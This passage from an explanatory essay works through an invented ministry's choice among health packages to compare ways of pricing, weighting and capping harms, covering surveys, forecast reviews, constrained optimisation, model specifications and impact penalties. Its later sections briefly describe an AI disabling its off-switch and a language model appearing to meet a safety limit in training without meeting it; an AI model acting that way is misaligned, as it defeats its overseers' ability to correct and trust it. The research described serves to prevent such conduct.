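| Value of custom per household a year | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $7.88 billion | $11.4 billion | $16.4 billion |
| $1,000 | $7.68 billion | $10.8 billion | $12.6 billion |
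| $3,000 | $7.28 billion | $9.6 billion | $5.0 billion |
| $10,000 | $5.88 billion | $5.4 billion | −$21.6 billion |

C is worth $5 billion more than B before counting custom, but it affects 3.2 million more households. Dividing $5 billion by 3.2 million shows that B overtakes C when custom is worth more than about $1,560 a year to each household, or a little over $4 a day. The same method shows that A overtakes B above $8,800 a year.

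The recommendation therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured. Better forecasts of deaths and jobs would move the crossing points but wouldn't show which side of them the country is on. The recommendation also depends on the other prices. If a death averted were worth $4 million instead of $2 million, B would overtake C only above about $3,310.

### What is a food custom worth?

Customs have no market price, so economists can look for clues to their value in what people already do, such as how much extra a family spends on ingredients for a traditional feast. But people may value a custom far more than its ingredients cost. The usual alternative is a *stated preference* survey, which asks people directly how much they value the custom or has them choose between imaginary packages that differ in price.

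Surveyors can ask for a household's *willingness to pay*, the most it would give up to keep its food, or its *willingness to accept*, the least it would take as compensation for losing it. People usually give a much higher answer to the second question, partly because they can't pay more than they have. A family living on $3,000 a year could hardly offer $1,500 to keep its cooking, but it might refuse twice as much to give it up. People also tend to value what they already have more than what they might gain, and some things have no good substitute at any price.

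The choice of policy could depend on how the question is worded. Suppose households in the invented country would pay an average of $600 a year to keep their customary food, but would want $3,000 to give it up. The ministry should choose C if it uses the first figure and B if it uses the second. The second figure, willingness to accept, seems the fairer measure here because the families already have their customs and the ministry proposes to take them away.

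Survey answers are also unreliable when people have never had to consider that kind of purchase. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans what they would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. People offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds and only slightly more to save 200,000. If the same is true of food, a household might give the same figure for losing one festival dish as for losing its whole cuisine.

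Many critics think better surveys would not help, because they deny that culture has a price. One of their arguments is that a custom belongs to a group. The assessors add up 3.8 million separate losses, but the value of a feast to one family depends on whether its neighbours still hold theirs. The 5% of households that keep their food under C would also lose something if no one came to dinner, but the table records no loss for them.

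The philosopher Mark Sagoff objects that such surveys confuse what people want as consumers with what they judge right as citizens. Someone might pay very little to keep a dish she seldom eats, yet think it wrong for a ministry to abolish it. Some people refuse to name a sum. If the assessors drop those answers or record them as zero, the average won't reflect the strongest objections.

A government that declines to put a price on custom still has to make the trade-off. A ministry that chooses B over C lets 2,800 more people die each year, and so acts as if custom were worth at least $1,560 per household. But that price follows from the decision, and the ministry need not have used it to decide. It could instead ask whether about 1,140 households should give up their customary food, and three or four people lose their jobs, to avert one death a year. People can debate that in a public meeting,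 where they can also hear from those who have lost a parent to heart disease.

### Assessing customs with the people who keep them

An assessment can also study a custom without valuing it. In 2004 the countries in the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted the Akwé: Kon guidelines, which are voluntary and cover developments that may affect sacred sites, or land and water that indigenous and local communities have traditionally used. Under them, developers should assess cultural, environmental and social effects together and involve the communities throughout, so that the people who keep a custom help decide what the assessment examines.

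The invented ministry could use this approach for its canteens. Officials would ask communities which meals matter, who cooks them, what purpose the meals serve, and what would have to survive for the custom to continue. They might learn that most families care little about an ordinary weekday lunch but a great deal about feasts, fasts and funerals.

This kind of knowledge can improve the plan as well as the estimate. Suppose the ministry kept the markets open and let families cook at home at weekends and on holidays, and this lowered the deaths averted under C from 8,800 to 8,500 and the share of households losing their customary food from 95% to 30%. The new plan would be worth $15.8 billion before counting the loss of custom, $600 million less than the original. But B would overtake it only if custom were worth more than about $7,330 per household, compared with $1,560 under the original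 plan. The ministry's choice would therefore depend much less on the value of custom, which it still would not know.

The guidelines were written for projects such as a dam or a mine, where it is fairly clear which communities are affected, and they don't transfer perfectly to a whole country. Four million households have many cuisines and disagree about them, and the people who speak for a tradition are not always the ones who do the cooking. A woman who spends four hours a day at the stove may welcome the canteen even if her father-in-law says it will destroy the nation. A cultural assessment also produces no total, so a computer that ranks plans by a single score can't use the findings until someone turns them into a price or a cap.

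### How accurate have assessments been?

Researchers can compare the forecast cost of a rule with what it eventually cost, though they can't check the monetary value assigned to a custom in this way. Harrington and colleagues made this comparison for 25 rules, most of them American environmental and workplace-safety rules. They counted a forecast as accurate if the later figure was within the forecast's own margin of error or within 25% of the forecast.

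| | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution reduction | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

So the forecasts of total cost were too high far more often than too low. (The six underestimates given in the paper's abstract match the row for unit costs.) This is evidence against the suspicion that regulators understate costs to get their rules adopted.

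The forecasts are high partly because people adapt in ways that analysts don't foresee. When American regulators considered a strict limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle, they had an estimate that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. After the limit took effect, farmers found ways around the problem and destroyed three. Soft drink makers might similarly respond to B by using less sugar, and keep most of their workers.

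Some cost forecasts were also too high because the rules achieved less than planned. Companies spent much less than expected on a 1976 rule for coke ovens, mainly because many didn't fully comply. The two federal agencies in the sample, which regulate the environment and workplace safety, showed no consistent bias in their forecasts of cost per unit of pollution removed, so their overestimates of total cost partly reflect reductions that never happened.

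An error of this second kind would matter more to the ministry. Suppose people dislike the canteens and keep cooking in private, so that C averts a fifth fewer deaths than forecast, or 7,040. Its net value before counting custom falls from $16.4 billion to about $12.9 billion, and B overtakes it once custom is worth $460 per household instead of $1,560. Families who value their food highly are also the most likely to disobey, so the two uncertainties are probably correlated.

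Later work gives a similar but weaker result. Morgenstern summarises nine newer case studies, covering 34 outcomes of 24 regulations, and finds a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. There were large exceptions. In 2013 and 2014, credit prices under a renewable fuel rule implied costs up to 1,400% above the official forecast, partly because the advanced biofuels that the forecast relied on were slow to arrive. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, reviewed studies of 13 major environmental rules and found that most examined how firms had complied, while only some gave evidence on particular components of the cost per unit.

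These comparisons provide little evidence about omitted costs. Harrington and colleagues covered only direct costs, such as equipment and running expenses, because they could not obtain figures for indirect ones. They note that official analyses sometimes counted unemployment and plant closures, but never counted discouraged investment or the effects of people switching to other products. They think job losses from environmental rules have probably been quite small. They may be right, but fitting a filter to a chimney is a much smaller change than moving a country's meals into canteens. None of this evidence shows whether a forecast of 20,000 lost jobs would be right.

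The sample may also be unrepresentative. Agencies rarely check their past forecasts, since the law generally doesn't require it and the results might embarrass them. Outside researchers do most of these checks, and they choose rules that have good data.

A computer search that favours plans with errors that make their scores look better will also favour plans whose costs the assessors have underestimated. Harrington and colleagues describe this effect, the "winner's curse", in public building projects. Suppose ten plans would each really cost $1 billion, and each estimate is equally likely to be $0.8 billion or $1.2 billion. The estimates are right on average, but a planner who picks the plan with the lowest estimate will almost certainly pick one estimated at $0.8 billion, and will pay 25% more than expected. If the ministry uses a large search, it should therefore have the winning plan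 assessed again with fresh data.

### Can a language model do the assessment?

Assessments are slow and expensive, but Oppla, an online platform for environmental knowledge, advises against asking a language model to predict a plan's effects instead. Impacts depend heavily on local circumstances, so a model that doesn't account for them can give a very biased answer. Oppla's short guide to using AI in decision analysis suggests asking the model how earlier studies measured an effect, or whether a finished table of impacts looks reasonable.

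Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, tested a more structured method. They had GPT-4 write short stories set in the United States in 2029, each showing one harm from generative AI in the news media, such as unemployment among journalists. They then gave the model Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires certain AI systems to be transparent, for instance by labelling their output, and told it to rewrite each story as if that law were in force. If readers find the rewritten story less troubling, the law may be worth further study.

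The researchers began with 50 harms from stories written by a varied group of people. GPT-4 wrote three pairs of stories for each harm, and two of the researchers checked whether the stories showed it. They kept 39 harms, which left 117 pairs. Then 234 people in the United States rated the stories from 1 to 5 on how severe the harm was, how plausible it was, how many people it might affect, and how much it fell on vulnerable groups.

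On average, readers rated the original stories 3.66 for severity and the rewritten ones 0.38 lower. The fall was larger for harms to workers, at 0.63, but the researchers found no significant change for education, security or social cohesion. Readers thought the law might slightly increase people's weariness with the news, perhaps because labels give them one more thing to think about. An assessment should find side effects like this, and the researchers found this one because "media fatigue" was already on their list.

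GPT-4 did much worse without the list. When the researchers gave it only a broad theme, it kept writing about the same few harms. Of ten stories about well-being, nine dealt with mental harm and none with physical harm. Even when they asked specifically for physical harm, it wrote about anxiety and paranoia. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may come up with a wider range of harms, but the result suggests how a model could fail at scoping. A model asked ten times what might go wrong with C might mention jobs every time without ever mentioning funerals. It would be more useful if it were given an inventory drawn up by the people concerned.

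A deeper weakness is that the model writes the policy's success or failure into the story. In one story, Mary can't escape partisan news. In the rewritten version, she sees an "AI-generated" label on an article, questions it, and looks for opposing views written by people. Readers rated this version two points less severe. But real people might ignore the label, and the ratings don't measure whether they would. Barnett and colleagues therefore describe their results as perceptions and recommend using the method to choose which policies to test properly.

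The follow-up, *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, replaced the human raters with a second model and searched for combinations of policy measures. Members of the public had proposed between 16 and 31 measures for each of three harms. The search program scored a combination by adding the predicted reduction in harm to the measures' popularity with the public and subtracting their cost, with an adjustable weight on each of the three.

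The rating model, OpenAI's o3-mini, reproduced people's average ratings fairly well, with correlations of 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for the number of people affected, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the people hardly agreed with one another. In the earlier set of ratings, their agreement averaged 0.07, where 1 is complete agreement. The model was therefore good at predicting an average that described few of the individual raters. This is a serious drawback when assessing a policy that most people would tolerate and a minority would hate.

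When harm was the program's only criterion, it selected 11 measures on average and reduced predicted severity by 1.76 points. With equal weight on harm and cost and none on popularity, it selected just three measures, all of low or moderate cost, and still reduced severity by 1.67 points. The eight extra measures added only 0.09 points, about a twentieth of the total reduction, much as D averts only slightly more deaths than C.

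In 67% of the searches that ignored cost, the winning combination also contained at least one measure that an expert had judged illegal or technically impossible. One was a law against using AI to misrepresent facts, which would conflict with freedom of speech. The model had predicted how much less harm a story would contain if such a law existed, but the score did not account for whether a democracy could pass it.

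The experts were the four researchers themselves, who rated each measure's cost from 1 to 3, or 4 if the measure wasn't viable. They rated only the burden on whoever had to carry the measure out. If the ministry used the same scale for Package C, the cost of running the canteens would count, but the stallholders' lost trade would not, because the stallholders wouldn't have to carry out any of the measures.

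## How are known costs written into the objective as weights or constraints?

Once the ministry has a forecast of job losses, it can put that forecast into the system's objective in two ways. It can give each lost job a weight, *w*, and have the system maximise

deaths averted − *w* × jobs lost.

The weight is the number of averted deaths that the ministry would give up to save one job. The ministry can instead set a constraint that caps the number of jobs lost, and have the system maximise deaths averted among the plans that stay within the cap. Either method can rule out Package D, but only the cap can lead the system to select Package B.

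### Why no weight on jobs selects Package B

The table shows each package's score at five different weights.

| Weight (deaths per job) | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 4,000 | 5,999 | 8,798 | 8,960 | D |
| 0.03 | 3,940 | 5,700 | 8,200 | −3,000 | C |
| 0.26 | 3,480 | 3,400 | 3,600 | −95,000 | C |
| 0.27 | 3,460 | 3,300 | 3,400 | −99,000 | A |
| 0.5 | 3,000 | 1,000 | −1,200 | −191,000 | A |

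D wins only when the weight is below about 0.0005. C wins from there up to about 0.27, and A wins above that. The prices in the impact assessment, $60,000 for a job and $2 million for a death averted, give a weight of 0.03. Raising the weight from 0.26 to 0.27 would remove the canteens, leaving only the salt limits and the tobacco tax, and 4,800 more people would die each year.

The system skips B because moving from B to C loses fewer jobs per death averted (about 3.6) than moving from A to B (4). Anyone who gives each job a fixed weight and accepts the move to B must therefore also accept the move to C.

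On a graph of deaths averted against jobs lost, B lies slightly below the straight line from A to C. At 10,000 lost jobs, the line is at 6,133 deaths averted, while B averts 6,000. Maximising a weighted sum never selects an option that lies below a line between two others, even if it is a sensible choice.

Missing B isn't obviously a mistake if only jobs and deaths matter. Suppose the ministry ran C in provinces with four-ninths of the population and A in the rest, and the effects scaled with population. This mix would eliminate the same 10,000 jobs as B and avert 133 more deaths. But 45% of households would give up their customary food, compared with 15% under B, and a weight on jobs can't account for that difference.

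The ministry might also prefer B because each additional job lost does more harm than the last. It could then subtract 15 times the square of the number of jobs lost, in thousands. B would score 4,500, A 3,940 and C 2,800. B scores highest with any multiplier between about 9.3 and 20.8, so the failure comes from giving every lost job the same weight, and the ministry can avoid it without a cap.

### How a cap moves the harm

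A cap of 15,000 jobs selects B directly, because only A and B stay within it and B averts more deaths. Any other cap from 10,000 to 19,999 jobs also selects B.

Suppose the ministry instead chooses a cap of 50,000, which it thinks the country could tolerate. This rules out D, and the system recommends C. Compared with D, C saves 380,000 jobs, but 200 more people die each year and 95% of households must change what they eat. Some of the harm has shifted from slaughterhouse workers to households. A second cap, allowing no more than 20% of households to lose their customary food, rules out C, and the system recommends B.

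The harm can also move the other way. If the ministry had started with custom and set a single cap of 92% of households, it would have excluded C, at 95%, and ended up with D, at 90%.

A cap limits only the harm it covers. Neither of the ministry's two caps covers household budgets, so the system would still recommend B even if B's taxes on sugar and alcohol took a tenth of a poor family's income. A cap's effect also depends on how officials measure the harm. If they count lost jobs but not lost hours, a plan that cut 400,000 workers to one day a week would comply with any cap on job losses.

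Job losses up to the cap don't affect the system's recommendation. With a cap of 15,000, it would recommend B over a plan that averted 5,999 deaths with no job losses, because B averts one more death. Even a small weight on jobs would reverse that choice. But raising the cap by one job, from 19,999 to 20,000, switches the recommendation from B to C and averts 2,800 more deaths a year, though nobody thinks the 20,000th job matters that much. If the cap is below 2,000, no package qualifies, so the system can't recommend any.

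The ministry could reduce both problems by putting a weight on every job and setting a cap well above the level it hopes for.

### Limits for a system that acts repeatedly

The ministry might let a system adjust taxes and canteen hours every year for a decade, based on the latest results. Researchers model such a task as a *Markov decision process*. The system observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The system's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, π.

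In a *constrained* Markov decision process, whose theory Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 textbook, actions also incur costs, and each kind of cost has a limit:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ*c*ᵢ,ₜ] ≤ *d*ᵢ for every cost *i*.

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* (such as the deaths averted that year), *c*ᵢ,ₜ is the cost of kind *i* at that step, and *d*ᵢ is the limit on costs of that kind. E is the average over all possible random outcomes. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less.

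Discounting future losses can weaken a limit. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 a year, a job lost ten years from now counts as about a third of a job lost today. The system could comply with a limit of 15,000 lost jobs by delaying 40,000 losses for a decade.

A standard way to solve the problem is to turn the limits into weights, using a formula called the *Lagrangian*:

*L*(π, λ) = E[Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ] − Σᵢ λᵢ(E[Σ γᵗ*c*ᵢ,ₜ] − *d*ᵢ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0.

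Each λᵢ, called a *multiplier*, is the weight on one cost, and the training program finds its value by trial. The system improves its policy under the current multipliers. The program then raises the multiplier for any cost whose average is over its limit and lowers it, though never below zero, for any cost whose average is under.

In the one-off choice between the four packages, with a limit of 15,000 jobs and a multiplier that starts at zero, the system first picks D and breaks the limit. When the multiplier rises past 0.0005, the system switches to C, which loses 20,000 jobs and is still over the limit. When the multiplier passes 0.267, the system switches to A, which is well under the limit, so the multiplier falls and the system switches back to C. The system never picks B. The multiplier ends up close to 0.267, with the system choosing C about 72% of the time and A the rest.

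That is the correct solution to the problem as written, because the formula limits average job losses, and a 72% chance of C with a 28% chance of A averages 15,000. It also averts an average of 7,467 deaths, more than B does. But the ministry will adopt a food law only once, and if the draw selects C, 20,000 people will lose their jobs. To get B, the ministry has to apply the cap to each plan separately.

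The multiplier is still useful because it shows how many more deaths the system could avert for each extra lost job allowed. At 0.267, allowing another 1,000 lost jobs would avert about 267 more deaths a year on average. If a limit is so loose that the system would have met it anyway, its multiplier is zero. Officials who find it easier to name a tolerable number of lost jobs than to decide how many lives a job is worth can set the limit first, then check the multiplier and change the limit if they find the trade-off unacceptable.

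### Averages and rare disasters

A limit on the average loss can also allow a plan with a small chance of catastrophe. Suppose a new plan would switch the country to a healthier cooking oil from a single supplier and avert 7,000 deaths a year. There is a 98% chance that 5,000 jobs are lost, and a 2% chance that the supplier fails, restaurants and food factories close, and 400,000 jobs are lost. The average loss is 12,900 jobs, so the plan meets a limit of 15,000 on the average, and it beats B.

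The ministry could instead limit the probability of a bad outcome, for example by allowing at most a 5% chance of losing more than 15,000 jobs. The cooking-oil plan would still qualify, because its chance of disaster is 2%. It would qualify even if the disaster eliminated 4 million jobs, because this kind of limit doesn't depend on how far losses exceed the threshold.

*Conditional value at risk*, which financial economists use to measure investment losses, accounts for the size of the losses in the worst cases by averaging them over a chosen fraction of those cases. In the worst 5% of cases, the cooking-oil plan loses an average of 163,000 jobs, so a limit of 15,000 on this measure rules it out. If B's forecast is reliable, B loses 10,000 jobs in every case and passes.

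This stricter limit depends on knowing how likely the disaster is. If the assessors thought the supplier had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the average over the worst 5% would drop below 13,000 jobs and the plan would pass. No country has changed its cooking oil often enough to measure a probability that small, so the estimate would be partly guesswork. The ministry could avoid the guess by requiring a plan to stay within the cap in every scenario on a list, but it would have to think of including the supplier's failure, and a long enough list would rule out every plan.

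### From simulated robots to language models

In 2017 Joshua Achiam and colleagues published Constrained Policy Optimization, an early general method for training neural networks under limits of this kind. A training program that searches for the right multiplier can break the limit many times before finding it, which is dangerous if a robot is learning among people. Their method instead changes the policy in small steps. At each step it estimates how much a change could raise the cost, and makes the most rewarding change that should stay within the limit. They tested it on simulated robots, including one that had to collect apples and avoid bombs. The method guarantees only that the average cost will stay approximately within the limit.

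Safe RLHF, which a group at Peking University introduced in 2023, applied the Lagrangian approach to language models trained on people's ratings. People judged separately which of two replies was more helpful and which was less harmful. The group trained one model on each set of judgements, then used predicted helpfulness as the reward and predicted harm as a cost with a limit.

More recent work addresses weaknesses in limits on average cost. In a paper first circulated in late 2024, Xiyue Peng and colleagues pointed out that a language model can meet an average limit by being far too cautious with some requests and unsafe with others. They proposed penalising a violation on any individual request, so that an overcautious answer about kitchen knives no longer offsets a dangerous one about explosives. In 2025 Yaswanth Chittepu and colleagues tried to prevent a model from appearing to meet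 the limit in training when it doesn't actually meet it. Their method trains the model against a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit, then tests it on separate data and accepts it only if the average cost is below the limit with high statistical confidence.

Neither advance would help the butchers unless someone told the raters to look for lost livelihoods. A cost model learns what its raters judge. Raters who check replies for insults and criminal advice have no reason to mark down a polite plan to close every slaughterhouse.

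### Externalities at four levels

Nokhiz and colleagues suggest using weights, taxes and caps together and assigning each to a level of decision. Theirs is a position paper and does not test the proposal on data. They start from the plain objective, identify the people it affects and what those people want, and work out which bad practice caused the harm. They then choose a way to quantify the harm, consider how its effects feed back on one another, and decide which of four layers to include it in. Each formula below is a cost to minimise, and the last column applies it to the ministry.

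| Layer | Objective | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Cost of the plan + γ × harms − δ × benefits to outsiders, within available resources | A weight on each lost job |
| Regulatory | The physical objective + taxes − subsidies, within legal limits | A cap on households that lose customary food |
| Supervisory | Squared distance from targets + η × harms − θ × benefits | A yearly count of displaced workers still without jobs |
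| Strategic | A weighted sum of the regulatory objective, long-term goals and the goals of everyone affected | Whether children still learn to cook |

(The γ in this table is a weight, not the discount factor above.) Officials would update the weights as results came in. At the supervisory layer, the weight η rises in proportion to the change in observed harm, whereas a Lagrange multiplier keeps rising for as long as a cost is over its limit. If 100,000 butchers were out of work this year and the same number next year, the harm would not have changed, so η would stay the same.

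Nokhiz and colleagues illustrate the scheme with three companies. One assigns its employees time slots at the water cooler to cut waiting, and they lose the chance to talk. The remedy adds a term for each pair of employees, with a benefit if the two share a slot and a penalty if they don't. But the formula counts only benefits to the company, such as new ideas. Employees also valued each other's company for its own sake, and the formula still leaves that out. The ministry would make the same mistake if it valued festival meals only because they cheer people up and cheerful people have fewer heart attacks.

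The second company hires with software trained on biased records. The remedy is a constraint, based on an American guideline, that each group's hiring rate be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the company hires half the applicants from one group, it must hire at least 40% from every other. The third company pursues quarterly sales at its customers' expense, so the remedy adds λ times a measure of social welfare to its sales. That measure includes the company's own profits, so sales count both on their own and as part of welfare. Customers' interests therefore never get quite as much weight as the company's sales, however large λ is.

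Nokhiz and colleagues say that the right weights depend on context and that their scheme doesn't resolve conflicts of values. They ask how to compare an hour's delay in building a road with the displacement of a household. Their scheme would ensure that the calculation included the household, which the ministry's original request didn't do for the butchers.

### Keeping the objectives separate

Peter Vamplew and colleagues argue that designers shouldn't combine different goals into one number before the system learns. In their approach, the system keeps a separate score for each objective, and people choose the rule for comparing the scores. In a 2018 article they called aligning AI with human values a multi-objective problem, and in 2022 they replied to a paper by David Silver and colleagues, who had proposed that maximising a single reward is enough to produce intelligence.

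One reason to keep the scores separate is the dent in the graph. A system that has learned only to maximise a weighted sum will never produce an option like B, and changing the weight later won't help. A system with separate scores can apply a threshold rule, such as bringing job losses below 15,000 first and then averting as many deaths as possible. Separate scores also help when people change their minds. If the ministry decides next year that customs matter more than it thought, the system can compare its options again without relearning everything.

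A designer who already knows a consistent rule for ranking the packages can turn it back into one number. For instance, the score could equal deaths averted when fewer than 15,000 jobs are lost, and minus a million otherwise. The case for separate scores is strongest when officials don't yet know what they would trade for what, as is true of the ministry with food custom.

With separate scores, someone still has to choose between packages B and C. None of the four packages is worse than another in every column of the ministry's table, so a comparison without weights or limits rules none of them out.

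### Limits written in words

Language models take instructions in prose, so their developers can write limits without numbers. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which it revised on 29 October 2026. Anthropic does it in a constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026.

Some limits under the Model Spec are ordinary caps. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example in which a model has to book a business trip to London. It first proposes a budget of at most $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and it may not exceed either, even if doing so would serve the user. Other limits apply even though the user never states them. In another example, a user wants a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means, and the model learns that the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model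 may not invent a death in the family, so it has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

Users can remove some of these limits. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) sorted instructions into levels of authority, from root rules, which no user or developer can override, down to guidelines, which context alone can override. If two root rules conflict, the model should by default do nothing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds this hierarchy essentially unchanged but notes that the control of side effects has moved from the root level to the user level, so a user can explicitly override it. He regrets the move, though he reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new version gives clearer guidance on what a user has authorised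 and on trade-offs between goals.

The scope of the rule probably matters more to the ministry than its level. Under a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the model should treat the side effects "of its actions" as real unless instructed otherwise, even in what looks like a simulation. Deleting a file is plainly such an action, but recommending D in a report is less clearly one, because the ministry, not the model, would close the slaughterhouses.

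Other parts of the Model Spec apply more directly to the ministry's problem. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and that acting with care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Mowshowitz quotes another passage, in which the company wants the model to raise consequences the user may have overlooked without substituting its own judgement for the user's. A model that followed this would probably tell the ministry about the 400,000 jobs and leave the decision to the ministers. That seems right for an elected government, though the butchers, who are not the user, would depend on how the ministers responded.

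Anthropic's constitution addresses third parties more directly, comparing Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect other people. The factors Claude should consider include how likely and severe a harm is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and whether they consented. Claude should also be wary of flattening the world's diversity and respect existing institutions and ways of life, which would count against putting 95% of households on a fixed diet. The constitution absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. None of the four packages comes close to violating these prohibitions, so Claude would have to weigh all the other considerations without being given any numbers for them.

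*Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) defends open-ended standards over exact rules. Nay argues that designers can't write an if-then rule for every situation an AI system will meet, just as the parties to a contract can't foresee every event. Lawyers deal with this through standards, such as a fiduciary's duty to act in a client's interest, which people can apply to cases nobody anticipated. Nay also proposes public law as the best available record of a society's values because it has democratic backing, while conceding that it partly reflects who has held power. Public law is an awkward guide for the ministry, which is deciding what the law should be. Existing law permits both butchery and the sale of cigarettes, so the ministry can't use it to decide which to restrict.

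Developers leave this kind of decision to the model on purpose. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The model therefore has to decide which consequences are foreseeable, which ones the user has overlooked, and how prominently to mention them. Mowshowitz complains that several principles already support the answers to many of the new examples, so the examples teach little about hard cases. The choice between B and C is a hard case, and a model could recommend either while following both companies' documents faithfully. Models also don't follow these documents perfectly. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec.

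The advantage of a numerical weight over such judgement is that people can see it and object to it. If the ministry publishes a weight of 0.03 deaths per job, a trade union can argue for 0.1. When a language model balances lives against jobs in prose, there is no weight to look up, but the ministry could estimate one by asking the model to choose between B and C many times while varying the number of jobs that C would destroy. If the model switched from C to B when C's losses passed 40,000 jobs, it would be giving up 2,800 averted deaths to save 30,000 jobs, an implied weight of about 0.09. If the switching point changed each time the ministry reworded the question, the model would have no stable weight.

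## Can a system be kept from causing harms that nobody listed?

Weights and caps protect only what somebody has named. Even if the ministry caps both job losses and the loss of customary food, its system could recommend that police wake every adult at five each morning for a compulsory run. That might save many lives without eliminating any jobs or changing what people eat. Officials could add a rule against it, but the system would then recommend another plan that their rules had missed.

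*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) uses the goal "cure this person's cancer" to show how a list of forbidden harms grows. An AI could achieve this goal by killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body. Its designers can forbid killing, but a more powerful AI has more ways to do harm, so they would also have to rule out imprisonment, lost happiness, lost freedom and so on.

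### A penalty on change itself

Armstrong and Levinstein propose penalising the AI for changing the world much at all, whatever the change is. The AI maximises

*U* = *u* − *μR*,

where *u* scores the task, *R* is an *impact measure* (a formula that scores how much an action changes the world), and *μ* sets the strength of the penalty. They give *u* a maximum that the AI can come close to without much difficulty, but put no limit on *R*. An enormous change therefore costs more than any success at the task could earn.

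Defining *R* is difficult because everything an AI does changes something. An AI that serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits might decide a close election, but Armstrong and Levinstein wouldn't call that a high impact, since all sorts of minor events could have done the same. They therefore compare forecasts. In one version, designers choose a vast number of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. *R* is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of their values. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of the variables, though billions might be needed.

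The ministry can try the idea with only two variables by defining a package's impact as the number of jobs lost, in thousands, plus the percentage of households that must give up customary food. The impact is 7 for package A, 25 for B, 115 for C and 490 for D. The system scores each package by subtracting *m* times its impact from the deaths it averts. At *m* = 50, B scores highest with 4,750, followed by A with 3,650, C with 3,050 and D with −15,500. B stays first for any *m* between about 31 and 111. When *m* is above about 571, every package scores below zero and the system recommends doing nothing.

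Nobody knows the right *μ* in advance. Designers could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. That works for the ministry, because the first plan to appear is A, the mildest. But if the list contained only C and D, lowering *m* past about 77 would move the AI straight from recommending nothing to recommending the canteens. Armstrong and Levinstein warn of this kind of jump, where designers might lower *μ* a million times without result and the next step could be dangerous. There might even be no safe setting, because news that the AI had done something could itself affect the world.

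### Counting lost options

The ministry's impact score still relies on a list, which includes jobs and food. Two later measures need no list because they count the options that an action removes.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from how easily an AI can get from one state of the world to another. The *reachability* of state *y* from state *x*, written *R*(*x*; *y*), is 1 if the AI is already there. It shrinks by a factor *γ* for each step of the journey, and is 0 if the AI can never get there. *Relative reachability* is the average loss of reachability over all states:

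*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σₓ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0).

Here *s* is the present state, *s*′ is the baseline state, and |*S*| is the number of states. Breaking a vase makes every future state with that vase intact unreachable, so the penalty applies even though nobody mentioned vases.

The state in which families cook their own wedding feasts has a reachability of 1 today. With *γ* at 0.9 a year, its reachability would fall to 0.35, a loss of 0.65, if rebuilding the markets and relearning the recipes took ten years after Package C. If Package B disrupted the feasts and the government could restore them in a year by repealing the sugar tax, the loss would be only 0.1.

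A simpler measure would be based only on how hard it is to return to the baseline. But nobody can unbreak a vase, so an AI that broke one would already incur the maximum penalty, and breaking 99 more would not increase it.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats writing an objective as trial and correction. Designers state a goal, see what the AI does, and revise the goal. The worst mistakes make the corrected goal unattainable. Nobody knows in advance what that goal will be, but very different goals often depend on the same things, so an AI that keeps many goals attainable will probably keep the right one attainable too.

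Their method gives the AI a set of auxiliary goals. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward it could still earn on goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing:

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

The AI then maximises its ordinary reward minus *λ* × penalty ÷ scale, where the scale is usually the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅). If doing nothing leaves two auxiliary goals worth 10 each, and a plan changes those values to 4 and 13, the penalty is 6 + 3 = 9. Dividing by the scale of 10 + 10 = 20 gives 0.45.

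This formula penalises gains as well as losses, whereas relative reachability counts only losses. It penalises gains because an AI that is about to be shut down could pursue almost any goal better if it disabled its off-switch, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalise this.

But a health ministry wants a large change. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising every difference can obstruct desirable change more than penalising only losses does. If every 100 deaths averted also adds one point of impact, the scores become 47 for A, 85 for B, 203 for C and 580 for D.

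| Recommendation | *m* if only harms count | *m* if averted deaths count too |
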